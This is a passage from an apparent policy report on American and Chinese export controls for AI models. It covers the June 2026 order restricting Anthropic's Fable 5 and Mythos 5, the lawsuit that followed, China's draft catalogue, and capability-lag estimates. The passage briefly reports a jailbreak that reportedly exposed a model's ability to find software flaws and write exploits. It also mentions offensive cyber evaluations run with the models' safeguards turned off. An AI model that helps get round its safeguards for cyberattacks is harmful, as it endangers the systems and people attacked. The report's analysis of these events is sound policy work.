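Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count in the estimate. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations, 4 percent below the threshold. Training on another 2 trillion tokens would put it over the threshold. A developer could therefore have avoided the rule by stopping training slightly early, and its model would have been nearly as good. A model distilled from a stronger one could have been much further below the threshold. With 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it would take 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

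BIS meant the threshold to rise as open-weight models improved. According to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened the American control by releasing a better open-weight model.

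The rule also covered foreign models trained on chips subject to American controls. A Chinese company would have needed a licence even to give the weights of its own model to another company in China. BIS had little chance of detecting such a transfer. The rule didn't apply to published weights, which gave the company another reason to publish.

The rule's security conditions may have been its most useful part. A company storing controlled weights abroad under the allied exception would have had to keep them on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company would also have had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface. Unlike the draft SL5 standard, the rule gave companies a fixed figure to work to.

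BIS never enforced any of this, and its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. Unless another classification covers them, closed weights are now probably EAR99 items, which a laboratory can usually send abroad without a licence.

The gap matters little for sales or theft, because American laboratories have little reason to sell their best weights to a Chinese company and a licence requirement wouldn't stop a thief. It matters more for foreign data centres, where the laboratories have commercial reasons to run models. American export rules no longer include security standards written for weights stored there.

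### Weights and foreign employees

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian, and one with permanent residence in the United States wouldn't count as a foreign person.

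Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an employee who works directly with weights probably does receive technology in this sense, because the weights and the model's architecture together make up the working model. The 2025 rule would therefore have required laboratories to get licences for many of their researchers if BIS hadn't exempted permanent employees. The exemption would have let an Indian citizen on Anthropic's permanent staff, for example, keep working with its largest model.

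That exemption protected hiring, but it left most insiders outside the control. This was a reasonable choice, because excluding people for their background does little to protect a laboratory.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government intervened three days after Anthropic's Fable 5 became available, according to *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* (Thubron). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak that might let people use the model for cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Public reports said the jailbreak gave access to the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write code that exploits them.

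On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a usually confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a transaction that the published rules may allow. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or its other new model, Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

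Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026). Even an American company's account might be used by foreign employees. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including the American organisations that might have used them to find and fix their own flaws.

Lutnick gave two legal grounds. The first, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, covers interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security.

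Anthropic replied the same day that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It said the order didn't meet that standard, according to S&P Global (2026). It also said the jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months. If so, the order left the same weakness in place elsewhere. Officials could reasonably answer that a jailbreak is more dangerous in a model that is better at finding flaws. Officials said Anthropic hadn't responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

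The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review licence applications, but no interagency review preceded this letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters don't require one. He declined to confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House, and said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on "a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was the job of CAISI, the federal testing body. He didn't describe the tests or their results.

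On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing the models. Axios couldn't establish how the company had dealt with the jailbreak. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to the Atlantic Council.

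A single letter to Anthropic may have influenced releases across the industry. On the day of the second letter, another company said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and called this a short-term step. OpenAI had also gone through government reviews that it considered unsustainable.

### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes litigation software, sued the government on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claims a contractual right to use the model and argues that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction.

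Anthropic is not a party to the case. Its own lawsuits concern the government's attempt to put it on a supply-chain blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*.

No ruling in Legion's case appears to be public as of early December. The court might dismiss the case as moot, since Legion has the model back. Legion could reply that the department has never given up the power it claimed and could send a similar letter at any time. A dismissal would leave the main legal question open until the next order.

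### Is an answer a "release" of the model?

The government's case depends largely on what "release" means. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one either, because neither necessarily reveals the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees the answer but not the weights, architecture or source code. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls, and all three were still on its website when the letter went out.

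The government could argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a release. Harvard Law Review tests this argument by comparing it with the treatment of software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but excludes object code, the version that computers run. An engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the law doesn't treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as an export.

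The comparison works well for foreign nationals in the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an ordinary export. Unlike someone who receives object code, however, a user of Fable 5 doesn't get the program, only answers from a model that stays on Anthropic's or its cloud provider's machines.

Distillation is also a poor justification for an order this broad, because most users never attempt it. If the possibility of distillation made every answer a release, every closed model would count as released to every foreign customer, including someone in Canada asking about a contract. A control aimed at distillers would target bulk collection and fake accounts. Public reports about the June order concern a jailbreak and cyberattacks, not distillation.

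The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a more promising theory, that an individual answer might be controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. If a model gave a foreign user detailed instructions for making a controlled item, the laboratory would have released that information, just as if an engineer had emailed it. On this theory, BIS could regulate specific dangerous answers without showing that the user received the model. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

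### Do the stated grounds fit?

The military-intelligence provision addresses part of the problem. Mayer Brown sees good support for the risk that foreign military intelligence would want these models, because they can reportedly attack computer systems. But the provision concerns a defined group of countries, and the order also applied to Canadians and Britons. The firm says no earlier control on these grounds covered every foreign person.

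Evasion is a real problem, but it supports strict identity checks on everyone who wants the most dangerous functions more than it supports a rule based on nationality. The government could say that a narrower order would have been easy to evade, because distillers already use false accounts and blocking users who appear to be in China wouldn't keep Chinese intelligence out. But a nationality check would also have admitted a Chinese intelligence officer using a stolen American identity, and it would have excluded Anthropic's British engineers.

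The emerging-technology ground has a procedural problem. In Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before the government identifies such a technology. Kessler answered that is-informed letters don't need interagency review. That may be right about the EAR provision, but it doesn't settle what the statute requires when the department also relies on the emerging-technology section.

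Other legal powers don't fit much better. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers more kinds of transactions than export law. But Congress barred using the act to control "informational materials", and Legion argues that this protection covers Fable 5. BIS could also have used its list of controlled items, but the classification created for model weights was no longer in use.

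The order therefore looks legally weak under current regulations, and weakest for foreign nationals inside the United States. Congress could change that by passing the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that covers remote access to controlled items. BIS has a weaker case here than for its November rule on rented chips, because no hardware or weights cross the border when Anthropic uses a US data centre to answer a prompt.

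### The rules that companies set

With the June controls gone, each laboratory again decides which Chinese-owned companies may use its models. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. The list restricts what the Pentagon buys but doesn't restrict sales by American companies, and the Atlantic Council says export law doesn't stop the subsidiaries from using the models.

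| Company | Its rule, according to Atlantic Council |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Limits access in China and Hong Kong |
| OpenAI | Restricts access in China and Hong Kong; allows some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, where it can enforce its protections |
| Google | Permits services in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that ban distillation |

Anthropic has reportedly also acted against Chinese distillers that worked through Singapore subsidiaries. In June, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation, so it sometimes enforces its terms against large customers. But it acted after the suspected copying, and a company that depends on detection will miss distillers who hide well.

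Because these rules differ, Chinese companies can choose between suppliers. If Anthropic refuses to serve a subsidiary, the subsidiary can try Google, whose models may be good enough for the same purpose. A laboratory that refuses also loses revenue to a competitor while doing little for national security.

Supplying a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary isn't necessarily harmful. An online shop in Singapore may want a model to answer customers' questions, and it pays an American company that can record how the shop uses the model. The danger is that the parent company uses the same account for distillation or for work it couldn't do openly. Outsiders can't tell which happened in the reported cases, because the companies' records are private.

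The Atlantic Council compares these customers with spyware makers, which have avoided one country's restrictions by setting up subsidiaries in others. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, reached the European market through a subsidiary outside Israel. The Atlantic Council recommends that AI resellers and business customers disclose their real owners, and that officials track the people who run restricted companies as well as the companies' names. It also suggests building on the suspended BIS rule about half-owned subsidiaries, but that rule extends the Entity List, not the Pentagon's list. Even a listed subsidiary could keep sending prompts if answering them isn't an export.

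### What allies can rely on

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning or contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The paper, by two University of Surrey researchers, argues that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence and that the United States has now shown it can withdraw them within days, even from allies. Axios also reported that the loss had set back allies' cyber capabilities.

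The immediate harm was probably small. Few organisations could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say that basic security failings still cause most successful intrusions. The effect on confidence may last longer, because the first American exemption went to organisations "that operate and defend critical infrastructure" in the United States, so a British hospital or a Japanese power company had to wait.

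Most allies can't replace the models by training their own. The cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 8 to 43 in three years. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on hardware they control, pool resources with neighbours, and keep open-weight models in reserve.

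An open-weight model is a dependable reserve in that nobody can switch off a copy a government already has, but it may be weaker than the best closed models. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The test measured attack, not defence, and the testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the results are only a rough guide to how much capability a defender would lose by switching from a closed model to an open-weight one.

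Many allied governments would also worry about using Chinese models for national cyber defence. But an American order meant to keep a model from Chinese intelligence could encourage allied companies to build on Chinese models. Washington could reduce that incentive without giving up much by promising allied governments a notice period and including their main cyber defenders on any future list of trusted partners from the start.

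### The case for a statutory process

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies rather than rules that apply to everyone. In its November chip rule, BIS gave itself another power to send such letters, according to WilmerHale. Private letters make it hard for other developers to know what would bring the same treatment. The House members asked whether other unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same dangerous ability. If they did, switching off Anthropic's models would have protected very little.

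Kessler pointed to the executive order of June 2026, under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't provide that access. A laboratory might well conclude that the scheme is in effect compulsory, though it lacks the published criteria or right of appeal that a compulsory scheme would normally have.

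Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but he also told the committee that more regulation doesn't mean more national security. The best argument for letters is that they are fast, because the government can't spend a year writing a rule when a new model has a flaw that lets attackers use it. Within about two weeks, the June letter got the company to make commitments that satisfied Lutnick.

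Congress could keep that speed and add safeguards. It could let the Commerce Department restrict a model immediately for, say, 14 days. Any extension would require other agencies to agree, and the developer would first have to see the evidence and have a chance to fix the problem. The tests for dangerous capability would have to apply equally to every developer. Officials could publish the criteria but keep sensitive results classified. Without new legislation, Mayer Brown suggests, BIS could describe the models of concern in a temporary classification, 0Y521, so that developers at least know which models are covered.

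A statute would also have to specify whose access needs a licence. Congress could require one for companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate, which would cover the Singapore subsidiaries without cutting off an American start-up's staff in Canada. Laboratories would then have to find out who owns each business customer, which would be manageable for large accounts but expensive for thousands of small ones. Some resellers using false identities would still get through.

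## How does China protect its own AI technology?

On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding AI models to the country's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. If Beijing adopts the draft, China will have a general licence requirement for the weights of its largest models, a rule the United States no longer has. Chinese laboratories could still publish their weights if they file with the ministry first.

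### What the draft would add

MOFCOM has revised the catalogue several times since 2001. Recent additions were mostly methods for processing rare earths and making magnets and batteries, areas where other countries depend on China, according to ChinaTalk (2026). MOFCOM added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets to an American company, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

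Announcement 48 proposes 40 additions: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Companies couldn't export prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export restricted ones. The Beijing law firm JT&N counts 6 prohibited and 17 restricted AI items in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The table lists the main AI items, based on Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

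| Field | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of very large or leading models |
| Cyber | AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack critical systems | AI tools that find software flaws, above set benchmarks |
| Agents | High-performance agents for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure | Agents that plan, use tools or work together, above set thresholds |
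| Hardware | – | Design of certain AI and memory chips; methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |

The restricted list also includes voice recognition and translation of China's minority languages, which ChinaTalk groups with the controls that mainly protect state security.

### Which models would need a licence

A model offered as a service would need an export licence if its developer trained it on "important data". China's internet regulator defines this broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. According to JT&N, an exception applies if such data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and did not substantially improve research on core technology in its field. The developer must also secure the data and keep the model from reproducing it. Data that anyone can lawfully obtain in public doesn't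 count. If developers may measure the share in tokens, a training set of 20 trillion tokens could include up to 20 billion tokens of important data, or roughly 150,000 long books.

Separately, the core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model passes any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export, on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

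The Straits Times implies that a model must meet both the data condition and the 2-trillion-parameter test. Akin and JT&N treat them as separate items, so on their reading a model trained on no important data would still need a licence if it had 2 trillion parameters. Core technology includes the model's weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster.

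No Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. But four models exceed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. A model can meet the parameter test but not the operations test because many Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. At six operations per active parameter per token, Alibaba would need to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

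The parameter test therefore suits Chinese models better, but a laboratory could avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. Staying that small would limit a laboratory more as other models grow. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The ranking test could cover many more models. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often differ. Because heavy use counts, a cheap and popular model could need a licence even if it were well behind the frontier. A company could avoid the test by waiting a few months for better models to push its own out of the top ten.

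### What counts as an export

According to the ministry's explanation, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the controls depend mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a model through an API, website or app doesn't receive the technology, so the company needs no licence. BIS held a similar position before its June order to Anthropic. The ministry also excludes "lightweight" models that run on a customer's own device from the controls.

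Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, even if the Chinese company kept ownership and ran the servers itself. Companies using their own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence.

The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A laboratory would need an automatic licence to publish a new restricted model, and the ministry says the export could generally go ahead as soon as the laboratory filed. Once the weights were public, anyone could copy them without a licence.

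It isn't clear how automatic this licence would be. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute called the licence's practical meaning uncertain and said new compliance requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies. If officials can delay or refuse a filing, they can decide which Chinese models are available to the rest of the world.

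### The draft applied to Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the parameter test whatever its training cost or ranking. Moonshot has already published the weights, so the controls don't cover them, but they would still restrict any unpublished training code or checkpoints. The table assumes that Moonshot used no core data. If it did, the draft would prohibit exports of anything Moonshot hadn't already published.

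| Activity | What Moonshot would need |
|---|---|
| A foreign company downloads the published weights | Nothing |
| Moonshot sells access over the internet from China | Nothing |
| Moonshot runs an unpublished version on its own cloud abroad | Probably an automatic licence |
| Moonshot installs an unpublished version on a foreign customer's servers | An ordinary licence |
| Moonshot sends unpublished training code to a foreign partner | A licence, possibly automatic for joint research |
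| Moonshot publishes the weights of an equally large successor | An automatic licence |

Unless the final rule addresses adapted models, it could shift business from Chinese developers to their foreign competitors. If Moonshot adjusted K3 for a Malaysian bank and installed it on the bank's servers, it would apparently need a licence because the adjusted weights aren't public, even though nearly everything in the new model is. A Malaysian company could download K3 and do the same work without a licence.

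The ministry also hasn't defined "lightweight model". Moonshot could compress K3 or distil it into a smaller model for laptops, but nobody outside the ministry can say how small the result would have to be to count as lightweight.

### Registration and the wait for a final rule

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the listed technologies, including the prohibited ones. This applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license technology in China for use abroad, or let a foreign party take ownership or control of it, and in any other case MOFCOM specifies. Companies must also register exports that they had started but not finished by 16 October.

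Each company decides whether its technology is on the list. On the registration form, companies state who will receive the technology, what the recipient will use it for and how much the deal is worth. The form also covers "exports made without a contract", a category ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration. Interim registration gives officials a record of what companies export before the final rule is settled.

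On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). If so, registration took less than a week. But state media had a reason to publicise two easy cases, and we can infer little from them about how officials would treat a model that worried them.

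The comment period ended on 15 November, and MOFCOM doesn't appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, describes the additions as a proposal, so the registration requirement should still apply.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. The proposed ban may have influenced these decisions, but there are other possible reasons. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has warned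 that models will soon be capable of real harm. Alibaba could also earn more from a model that competitors can't host.

### Takeovers, travel and chips

In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI-agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. On 8 January, MOFCOM said it would assess whether the purchase complied with Chinese law on export controls, technology transfer and foreign investment, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026). The deal was later reversed because of a security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency.

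Announcement 48 would give Beijing a more direct way to stop similar deals. A change of control over listed technology in China already requires registration, and under the final catalogue it could require an export licence. ChinaTalk concludes that moving a company's headquarters abroad wouldn't free it from Chinese jurisdiction. This could discourage foreign investors from funding Chinese AI start-ups, since they would be less sure they could sell the companies later.

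China also tries to protect what its researchers know. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. No rule was published, so it is unclear how many people this affected or whether it still applies. Travel limits may keep some secrets in China, but they also make it harder for Chinese researchers to learn from American ones and give those already abroad a reason to stay there.

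Beijing also presses companies to avoid American chips, which protects them in case Washington cuts off the supply. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. This pressure helps explain why China had bought none of the newly permitted chips by April 2026, even though its laboratories were short of computing power.

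### Rare earths as leverage

Rare earths are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China controls much of the supply. On 9 October 2025, MOFCOM announced that certain foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025). For example, a $30,000 machine covered by the rule would need a licence if it contained $30 worth of Chinese rare earths. MOFCOM also said it would look more closely at exports connected with advanced chips and with AI that had potential military uses.

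MOFCOM presented these rules partly as a response to the American rule on half-owned subsidiaries, issued ten days earlier. MOFCOM's rules included a similar 50 percent test. Both governments suspended their measures in November 2025 as part of the trade truce.

In June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of companies with military ties. Two weeks later, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies, including drone makers, motor makers and rare-earth firms. The timing suggests retaliation, and CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026) notes that Beijing had promised "necessary measures" to defend its companies.

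Rare-earth controls don't stop anyone from taking Chinese AI technology, but they make it expensive for Washington to punish Chinese AI companies.

### Why Chinese laboratories give their weights away

A laboratory that is behind has less to lose by publishing its models. Few customers would pay a premium for the second-best model from an unfamiliar Chinese company, but many will try a free one, which they can run on their own machines without sending their data to China. ChinaTalk credits openness with winning Chinese companies trust, brand recognition and users around the world, at some cost in revenue.

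An industry ministry official said Chinese open-source models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). That is more than one download for every person on Earth, so many of them must be repeats, often by software. The figure shows that the models are popular, but it does not measure how many people or companies use them.

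Scarce computing power is another reason for Chinese companies to release open models. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, it acknowledged complaints that the model ran very slowly. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explains that an open model can run on someone else's hardware. An American hosting company can buy Nvidia chips that Moonshot can't, so American controls do less to limit the model's use. Moonshot gains users without paying for the chips, but the hosting company collects much of the revenue.

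Outside developers also improve open models. Jin and colleagues found that at every model size, the best versions adapted by outside developers repeatedly matched or beat the official release on standard tests. The advantage shrank as models grew, so a laboratory publishing a model with trillions of parameters might get less of this free help.

The government has encouraged openness too. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 made open source part of its national digital strategy, and President Xi Jinping called for open-source development at a major AI conference in 2026.

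These reasons weaken as Chinese laboratories catch up. A leading model can attract paying customers without being free, and American competitors may learn something new from its published architecture. A company with enough chips to serve its own users no longer needs foreign hosts. More capable models are also more dangerous if misused, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

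Government policy may change as well. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Beijing uses technology to drive economic growth when it feels vulnerable and reasserts control when it feels strong. The paper is mainly about domestic policy, and it notes that China's weak economy was pushing Beijing toward growth rather than control. Still, the draft fits the pattern, since it followed a summer in which Chinese models had gained ground. Alibaba's decision to withhold its flagship model's weights could be an early sign of a wider change, but one release doesn't establish a trend.

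### Safety, leverage or keeping technology at home?

MOFCOM says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It also says the revision is routine and doesn't target any country. Safety is a convincing reason to ban exports of AI that writes malicious code, but a less convincing one to control chip design or methods of linking large clusters, which are valuable mainly because competitors want them.

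Safety also doesn't fully explain the licensing rules. Publishing a model is one of the cases that qualify for an automatic licence, even though it gives criminals and foreign militaries access to the model. MOFCOM hasn't said that a model must pass a safety test first.

The aim of keeping technology in China explains more of the list. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said its purposes include preventing the outflow of core technologies and protecting national security. The two aims overlap in Chinese policy. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security".

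Others see the draft as a source of leverage. Catherine Thorbecke, a newspaper columnist, argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it could cut off its models, though it isn't doing so. That threat would be much weaker than one involving rare earths. A factory needs new supplies of metal, but a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it indefinitely. Beijing could withhold only future models, and users could switch to another country's open model if a good enough one existed.

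MOFCOM's decisions on licences should make its priorities clearer. If it delays open releases mainly for models that are good at cyberattacks, its safety explanation will look more credible. If it holds back efficient training methods or refuses applications after a dispute with Washington, it is probably more concerned with competition or leverage.

### How Beijing's incentives differ from Washington's

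An export rule on model weights would change little for American laboratories, which already don't release the weights of their best models. A strict Chinese rule would reduce the influence Beijing has gained through open models, which is probably why the draft has so many exemptions.

The strongest US controls cover chips, which Chinese laboratories need and can't yet fully replace. China can't put comparable pressure on American AI laboratories by withholding its models, because the best American models are at least as good. It has more influence over companies and governments in poorer countries, which may not be able to afford the American models.

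China's catalogue applies to every destination, whereas American chip rules target China and other countries under a US arms embargo. But MOFCOM has promised to ease exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. This gives other governments a reason to join a Chinese-backed body, just as wanting Nvidia's chips gives them a reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

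## Have the controls and defences slowed Chinese AI?

American measures have probably slowed Chinese AI, but nobody can say by how much. Most measurements in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, about the same gap as in the previous three years. A steady gap could mean that the controls did little, or that Chinese companies would have caught up without them. In November 2026, reports from unnamed sources described delays at two leading Chinese laboratories.

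### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI, the US government's testing body, measures how far a Chinese model lags by finding an earlier American model that performs about as well. CAISI (2026) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old, though DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies an overall lag of about six months. On cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which implies a lag of about four months.

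Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one capabilities index. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones on the same index. Open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025. The best recent open-weight models are Chinese, but this comparison leaves out the closed models that some Chinese companies also sell.

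The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap had shrunk during the year, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models with best American ones | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models | About 8 months |
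| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with earlier American models | About 6 months; 4 on cyber |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones, on cyber | 4 to 7 months |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Chinese and American models on cyber tasks but doesn't estimate the gap in months. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The models were also asked to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models were able to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 had therefore improved on GLM-5.2, a Chinese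 model only a month older, but remained well short of the frontier.

### How a score becomes a number of months

To turn a score gap into months, researchers need to know how fast the frontier is moving. On Epoch's index, the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year (Epoch AI gives 14 for the period since September 2024). At 15 points a year, a 5-point gap is 4 months:

lag in months = 12 × score gap ÷ points the frontier gains in a year

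By this formula, Edwards and Emberson's average gap of 8 points would be about 6.4 months, not the 4 months they report. The figures differ because companies release models only every few months, so the best score rises in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 writes that researchers can count from the nearest frontier model above the Chinese one, count from the nearest one below it, or compare smooth trend lines. Either of the first two methods can misstate the gap, so scaling01 prefers the third.

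Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, shows how much the estimated lag depends on the method. It scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, between Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier, and GPT-5 (150), released more than eight months earlier. The leading model when K2.6 came out was 6.1 points ahead, which the formula converts to about five months. So the same model can be five or eight months behind, and Epoch's margin of error for its score covers nearly 11 points, or almost nine months of progress. A difference of a month or two between two published lags therefore means very little.

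These comparisons are also limited because they count from a model's release, but laboratories use their best models internally first, and Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release. The gap between the two countries' best models could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones.

### Why some tests show almost no gap

Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). CAISI's results suggest why such a figure can mislead. The table compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the May evaluation.

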